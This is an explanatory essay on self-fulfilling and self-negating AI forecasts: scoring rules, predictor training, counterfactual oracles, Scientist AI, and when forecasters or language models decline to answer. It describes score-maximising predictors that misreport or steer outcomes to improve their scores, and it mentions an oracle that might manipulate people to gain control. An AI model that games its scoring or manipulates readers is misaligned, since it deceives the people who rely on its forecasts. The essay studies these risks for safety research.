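With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule gives the same guarantee. For three outcomes, the expected scores form a landscape in which each point is a set of probabilities and its height is the expected score for reporting those probabilities when they are true. Moving the report a short way along a contour of equal height lowers the expected score very little, and the true probabilities may shift uphill in response, where the score is higher. The predictor then gains by misreporting. With only two outcomes, the points lie on a line, so there is no contour to move along.

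The proof establishes a small error, about 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small. Errors under the ordinary Brier score can be larger. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. A report that gives one outcome 7 percentage points too much and another 7 too little is about that far off.

The bounds all assume a smooth response, so the continuity theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists. Oesterheld and colleagues leave responses with jumps to future work. In the factory, the slope is infinite at 30%, so the bound sets no limit. No scoring rule could help, because every report is at least 30 points from the truth. Boeken and colleagues call a scoring rule proper only if a correct forecast gets the best score, so by their definition no rule is proper for the factory.

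The score-maximising predictor would still be dishonest even if a self-consistent forecast existed. Suppose the engineers read the forecast from a slightly unreliable display, so that the chance of a breakdown falls steadily from 1 when the predictor announces 29% to 0 when it announces 31%. A forecast of about 30.4% is then self-consistent, with an expected penalty of 0.21. But announcing 31% still prevents every breakdown and incurs a penalty of less than 0.10, so the predictor announces 31%.

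Boeken and colleagues propose a more direct remedy that penalises only the error and not the unpredictability. Nobody can observe R(p) directly, but two independent results that follow the same forecast are enough to estimate the error. If two similar machines get the forecast p and their results are y₁ and y₂, the average of the product (p − y₁) × (p − y₂) is (p − R(p))². In the example where 40% was the only self-consistent forecast, an honest 40% now has an expected penalty of 0, compared with 0.04 for a report of 0.

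This remedy doesn't change the result for the original factory. Each forecast there makes the outcome certain, so the whole penalty already came from error, and a forecast of 30% still has the lowest penalty. Even a predictor with no incentive to make the world predictable would prevent the breakdown when the threshold is 30% and allow it when the threshold is 70%.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

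Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, who wrote the scoring-rule paper with two co-authors, also analysed predictors that don't account for their own influence when optimising their forecasts. They describe a "stop-gradient", a point in the training calculation beyond which the effects of changing the forecast don't count. Training moves the predictor towards the forecast that would have scored best given what happened, and ignores that a different forecast might have changed the outcome. The gradual and fully refitted predictors both learn this way.

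A predictor might acquire this habit by training on historical data, which its forecasts can't affect. Treutlein and Hudson model its reasoning as a game between two parts. One part chooses the forecast that best fits the predictor's beliefs about the event, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. They prove that the game is in equilibrium only at a self-consistent forecast. They consider such a predictor safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports what it believes and does not choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal.

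If no forecast is self-consistent, the game has no equilibrium, and the result depends on how the predictor updates. In the factory, a predictor that updates in small steps makes forecasts that look calibrated, while one that updates completely is always wrong. Both ignore their own influence, so knowing that a predictor does this is not enough to determine what it will announce.

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, whether the system reaches it depends on how the system updates. A gradual predictor with small enough steps will settle at a nearby self-consistent forecast if the slope of R there is below 1. A fully refitted predictor settles there only if the slope is between −1 and 1. With the unreliable display, the slope is −50, so the gradual predictor hovers around the self-consistent 30.4%, but the fully refitted one still swings between 0 and 100%.

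Treutlein and Hudson also consider a predictor that learns from the average of all past results, a version of what Stuart Armstrong called a backwards-facing oracle. They prove that if its forecasts converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, that value is self-consistent. The factory example shows why continuity matters. If a predictor starts with a forecast of 0% and then always announces the past frequency of breakdowns, its next forecasts would be 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, 40%, 33%, 29% and so on. These forecasts converge to 30%, which is not self-consistent.

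The developers could easily miss this, because they would see forecasts settling at 30% and breakdowns on 30% of days, and might conclude that training was complete. But if they stopped the updates, the machine would either never break down again or break down every day, depending on whether the last forecast was above or below the threshold.

Using many forecasters does not solve the problem either. Treutlein and Hudson show that if a market announces the average of many small traders' forecasts, and the response is smooth, the equilibrium forecast is close to self-consistent. But the factory responds at a threshold. Suppose every trader there reports 30%. Anyone who reported less would pull the average below the threshold and cause a breakdown, raising their penalty from 0.09 to more than 0.49. So no trader has a reason to change, and the market announces a 30% chance of a breakdown even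 though none occurs.

### How influence can return

Developers may accidentally reward a forecast's influence even when they intend to ignore it. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training methods that keeps the one with the best total score. In the factory, such a search might vary the step size and the starting forecast. Steps of 1% lead to an average penalty of about 0.21, while a predictor that starts at 30% and never learns has a penalty of 0.09. The search would therefore select the predictor that never learns, which is again the score-maximising predictor.

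Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, since it tries out different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. Hudson adds that a model might learn to search for high-scoring predictions even if nobody designed it to.

Training a language model to forecast from old news doesn't teach it how people react to its forecasts or reward it for influencing them. If someone then publishes its forecasts and people react in a way that makes every possible answer wrong, that training doesn't determine what the model will do. Further training on the results would push it towards one of the factory's three patterns, depending on the method.

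### What proposed AI predictors would announce

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design for an oracle AI called "Scientist AI". They raise the concern that even a purely predictive system could choose among several self-consistent forecasts, and so choose what happens.

Heitzig describes a 2026 version of the design in which one component estimates probabilities and another, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. The estimating component treats a published forecast as set from outside, so it can answer that a breakdown is certain if the factory publishes 20% and impossible if it publishes 40%. These answers are correct even if no forecast is self-consistent, and together they form a response schedule.

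The Scaffold still has to choose what to publish, using criteria that its designers write down in advance and others can audit. Heitzig mentions two that are relevant to the factory. One favours a small gap between the announced and resulting probabilities, and the other favours a lower predicted chance of harm. The gap is smallest at 30%, so under the first criterion the Scaffold would publish the same number as the score-maximising predictor. If the engineers' threshold were 70%, the criteria would conflict. The gap would be smallest just below 70%, but the machine would then break down. A forecast of 70% or more would prevent the breakdown but be much less accurate. The designers would have to decide in advance which criterion takes priority.

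*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) focuses on training the estimating component. It requires the training to be "consequence-invariant", which roughly means that swapping the consequences of the predictor's outputs would not change what it learns. Such training can't reward a forecast for preventing a breakdown, so it removes the score-maximising predictor's incentive to announce 30%, but it does not by itself determine what to announce instead.

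Bengio and others have also suggested asking such systems only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the answer describes the wrong world. This matters less for the factory. If the engineers do nothing without a forecast, the answer is 100%. Although that is wrong about today, it correctly tells the engineers what will happen if they leave the machine alone, which is what they need to know. The Bay Area's ozone forecasts, which ignored any drop in driving, were useful for the same reason.

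Heitzig's own proposal always specifies an output, even if the response jumps. The predictor reports a set of probabilities, and readers may act on the whole set or any part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result, and if several sets qualify, the predictor reports the smallest.

The set for the factory must contain 1, because the machine breaks down without any forecast. It must also contain 0, because the engineers would prevent the breakdown if they acted on "100%". If they acted on "0%", the machine would break down, which the set already covers. If they acted on both numbers together, the machine would either break down or keep running, and the set covers both results. The report is therefore {0, 1}, the same set that Campbell-Moore found for Alice.

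If the predictor has to report an interval, as Heitzig suggests for simple questions, the answer becomes "anywhere from 0 to 100%". Heitzig accepts such an answer when the outcome really is that open, but it is useless to someone who only wants to know whether the machine will break down today.

The engineers can still use this report. Heitzig suggests that an AI safety filter could compare the highest of a range of harm estimates, rather than a single estimate, with its limit. If the engineers do the same, they will service the machine whenever the report is {0, 1}. If the machine would run well without servicing that day, the report would be {0}, and they could skip the servicing. If it would break down whatever they did, the report would be {1}. So they can see from the set when servicing would make a difference, and nobody could mistake {0, 1} for an ordinary three-in-ten risk, as they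 could a forecast of 30%.

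## The AI forecaster that may decline to answer

Heitzig's predictor reports "anywhere from 0 to 100%" when the outcome is that open. A predictor could instead decline to answer, which might seem simpler. It can't be inaccurate if it makes no claim, but people react to its silence as they do to a forecast.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to forecast which of its 1,000 employees will resign this month, and employees can read the forecasts about themselves. Nadia, a contrarian, has already decided to resign.

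| What the system announces | What Nadia does |
|---|---|
| "She will resign" | stays |
| "She will stay" | resigns |
| Nothing | resigns |

Neither answer is self-consistent. If the system says nothing, Nadia resigns and its record contains no mistake.

Heitzig also treats a refusal as a report with its own outcome, but in that design a refusal can never be the final answer. A self-consistent set must include whatever would happen after a refusal, so it can't be empty. For Nadia, the set contains both outcomes, as it did for the factory machine.

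### What people can infer from silence

Suppose the system is silent only about people like Nadia, who would defy either answer and would resign if they heard nothing. Anyone who knows this policy can infer from the silence that she will resign. Her manager could start looking for a replacement, and would be right to, as long as Nadia doesn't make the same inference.

If Nadia takes the system's silence to mean that she will resign, she defies that prediction and stays. Once people expect this, they will take silence to mean that she will stay, and if Nadia follows their reasoning, she resigns. Neither reading of the silence is self-consistent, so the original problem returns. The system still hasn't said anything false, but only because it has left the forecasting to its readers.

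What people can infer from the system's silence depends on what the unanswered cases have in common. If it also declined to answer about contrarians who had decided to stay, people could infer from its silence that someone was a contrarian, but not what they would do.

Silence that reveals something can be harmless. In the factory, the machine would break down unless the engineers serviced it. If the system is silent only when servicing would make a difference, the engineers can service the machine whenever the system is silent. This works because they treat the silence as information about the effect of servicing, rather than as a prediction that the machine will break down. They learn the same thing from it as from the report {0, 1}.

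### Why silence can sound like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that silence can reveal as much as a statement. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it to buyers at no cost or say nothing. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller had a 1, 2 or 3, and would pay only 2, so sellers with a 3 would speak up too. Buyers would then pay a silent seller only 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers treat silence as proof of a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

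This result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Suppose half of all sellers don't know their product's quality and so can't prove it. Buyers then value a silent seller's product at about 2.57, because the seller may be one of those who don't know. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose, but sellers with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent because buyers can't distinguish them from the uninformed sellers.

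An AI forecaster isn't selling anything, and its silence need not be bad news. But its readers can reason the same way, by asking which answers would have led to silence. Someone other than the forecaster may also decide whether a forecast is shown. If employees could choose whether to show their manager the forecasts of whether they will stay, those predicted to stay would show theirs, and the manager would become suspicious of everyone else.

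*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how far people draw this inference. In the experiment, one player chose whether to disclose private information before another player acted. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although in theory all but those with the very worst information have something to gain by disclosing it. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

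Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much the informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected the others to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. They seem to have hidden bad news partly because they expected to benefit from doing so.

Readers might therefore fail at first to infer what a forecaster's silence reveals. This would be less likely to last if the system forecast resignations every month, because managers would soon see what happened to the people it had refused to discuss. The experiment is weaker evidence about a forecaster with no bad news to hide, since readers would have to work out a different reason for its silence.

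### Making silence less revealing

The company could make silence harder to interpret by refusing some questions that the system could answer. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 employees are contrarians like Nadia. Of the other 980, 80 will resign and 900 will stay, whatever they hear. The table assumes that Nadia and the other contrarians don't try to interpret the silence.

| Policy | Employees without an answer | Share of them who resign |
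|---|---|---|
| Refuse only for the 20 contrarians | 20 | 100% |
| Also refuse for a random 5% of the others | 69 | 35% |
| Also refuse for a random 10% of the others | 118 | 24% |
| Also refuse for a random 50% of the others | 510 | 12% |
| Refuse for everyone | 1,000 | 10% |

Random refusals quickly remove certainty, but removing suspicion means giving up many correct forecasts. At a random refusal rate of 10%, the company loses 98 correct forecasts to protect 20 people, and someone without an answer is still more than twice as likely to resign as the average employee.

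Some databases also decline to answer a query if the answer would let someone work out a secret. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) describes a method that also hides some data that isn't sensitive. For example, if everyone in a job grade earns the same, a person's hidden salary can be worked out from their grade and the salary of a colleague in that grade. The method is designed to provide "full deniability", which is stricter than preventing people from working out the exact secret. By a similar standard, a silence that raises the chance of resignation from 10% to 24% still reveals something.

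Another policy is to rule out a whole class of questions in advance. Boeken and colleagues cite the example of a 2021 study by Bracher and colleagues, which kept its COVID-19 forecasts to short horizons. The researchers expected later changes in public health measures to have little effect on the numbers over a short period. Nobody could learn anything about the epidemic from the missing long-range forecasts, because the researchers would have left them out whatever they predicted.

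Declining a whole class of questions leaves the answerable ones unanswered too, and a hospital planning its staffing may need the longer forecast most. The forecaster also has to define the class before looking at the answers. If the company's system stopped forecasting for the sales department just after finding several contrarians there, people could draw conclusions from the timing.

Governments often answer questions about secret matters by saying that they can "neither confirm nor deny". Suppose journalists ask whether each of ten bases has nuclear weapons. If officials said "no" for the nine bases without weapons and refused to comment on the tenth, the refusal would amount to a "yes". So they have to give the same reply for all ten, including those where the truth would be harmless and reassuring.

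This works only while nobody makes an exception, and the pressure to make one is constant. People living near an empty base would like to hear that it is empty. Once officials tell them so, people near the other bases will ask for the same assurance, and the secret can unravel as it did for the sellers. A forecaster who gives the uniform reply also provides no information about the questions it covers.

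None of these policies hides much from Nadia. Random refusals may confuse her manager, but she knows that she is a contrarian. If she trusts the system to have detected this, she knows why it refused and, like Scriven's chooser, can try to reconstruct the secret prediction. The system's best protection is then that she may not be able to finish the calculation. Random refusals work better when the people who react don't know which kind of case they are in, as with engineers who can't tell whether a machine needs servicing.

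### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

A forecaster could instead predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this "counterfactual oracle" in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They worried that a very capable AI might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control, and they wanted to remove any reward for doing so.

The design works like this:

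1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually people do see it. The oracle is shut down first and gets a reward of zero, however accurate the answer turns out to be.
3. Occasionally the draw "erases" the answer, so that nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy under a proper scoring rule.

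The oracle can earn a reward only after an erasure, so its best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure. In symbols, if F is the quantity to predict, E is an erasure and o is the oracle's answer, then

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

The E outside the brackets means "expected value". If nobody reads the answer, it can't affect F. The outcome is then the same whatever the answer is, so exactly one answer is self-consistent, the one equal to that outcome. The proof doesn't require continuity, so a self-consistent answer exists even for subjects who react with a jump. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules also applies again, because the forecast no longer influences the event on which it is scored.

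The oracle's answer for Nadia is "she will resign". Suppose the draw erases one answer in 100. Each time that happens, Nadia sees no answer and resigns, so the oracle gets a perfect score. The other 99 times, she reads the answer and stays, which makes it wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated a milder version of this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 made-up companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Published forecasts were partly self-confirming. Publishing one changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network forecast 6.

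During training, the network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. Even a perfectly trained network's published forecasts would have been too low by 30% of the unpublished profit. Every company had a self-consistent forecast (10.5 for the company in the example), but training did not lead the network to give it.

Whether such an error matters depends on the question. In the same paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a test for an oracle that must choose from a short list of answers. A question is suitable if the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best answer after it speaks. "Will Nadia resign?" fails this test, but "Which company will earn the most?" passes in their example, because publishing the forecasts raises every profit by the same percentage and leaves the ranking unchanged.

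It can be good for a warning to become wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-negating. But the counterfactual oracle should state its premise explicitly in its answer. If Nadia reads the forecast and stays, "Nadia will resign" is false, but "Nadia would resign if she heard nothing" is still true.

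### Keeping the unread world separate

The oracle can learn only from cases in which people go without the answer. If it erases one answer in 100, it gets one scored result for every 100 questions, and someone has to make that decision without its help. The outcome must also be measurable after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors would test the treatment even when they couldn't see the oracle's prediction.

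People must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. Suppose two companies each run an oracle, with separate random draws to decide whether its answer is erased, and Nadia reads whatever either of them publishes. When the first oracle's answer is erased, she usually still reads the second oracle's prediction that she will resign, so she stays. The first oracle therefore learns to predict that she will stay, and so does the second. But when she reads that prediction she resigns, and both oracles have to change again.

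A shared draw that erased both answers together would prevent this. Without one, cases in which every answer went unread would be rare. If ten oracles each erased 1% of their answers independently, all ten would erase their answers to the same question only once in 10²⁰ questions.

Later work looks for ways to reason about a world in which nobody reads the answer, without relying only on real erasures. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The oracle's reward depends only on the unread copy, so it has no incentive to influence the real one. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. No real answer has to be erased, but the oracle is only as good as that model's predictions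 of what people do when they receive no answer.

### Language models that say "I don't know"

Recent research on when language models should decline to answer is almost entirely about ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and found that even the best models often gave a definite answer when they should have abstained. Larger models were no better at abstaining. Some of the questions have no known answer yet, and others rest on false premises, ask for opinions, are too vague or have answers that have changed since the model was trained. None of these categories covers a question that has no right answer because people's reaction to any answer would make it wrong.

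Other studies define abstention just as narrowly:

- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a set level.
- *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) identifies abstentions by 17 opening words, such as "Insufficient" and "Unknowable", which express missing information or uncertainty.
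- *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that earns a reward for answering "I don't know", with the size of the reward stated in the prompt.

A confidence threshold would not help with Nadia. A model that knew her plans could predict with 99% confidence that she would resign and still be wrong. A reward for abstaining could help if the training used real reactions to published answers. Suppose a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored 0 and "I don't know" scored 0.4. Either definite answer about Nadia would score 0, so the model would learn to say "I don't know", which would misdescribe its reason for abstaining, since it would know exactly how she would react.

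Current models also abstain so unevenly that their abstentions are hard to interpret. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models.

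Suppose a model abstains on 40% of answerable questions and 45% of unanswerable ones, and the two kinds are equally common. When it abstains, the chance that the question is unanswerable is only about 53%. An abstention therefore reveals almost nothing about which kind of question was asked, just as if the designers had chosen to refuse answerable questions at random, but users lose 40% of the answers they could have had.

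The Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is an exception, because it can abstain because of the influence its answer would have. Before releasing a prediction, the system estimates how likely a specified harm would be if it answered and if it abstained. If answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, it outputs "noprediction" instead. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% when the system abstains and 2% when it answers, answering roughly doubles the odds and raises the log-odds by about 0.7. With a limit of 0.5, the system would abstain.

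This rule is about harm, not accuracy. No forecast about Nadia is self-consistent, but the system could still release one unless the designers counted its effect on her as a harm.

The comparison also requires predicting how people will interpret "noprediction". Suppose the harm is a bank run, and depositors know that the system withholds dangerous answers. They may take its silence about their bank as a warning, which could raise the chance of a run from 1% to 5%. If answering carries a 2% chance of a run, it would then be safer than refusing.
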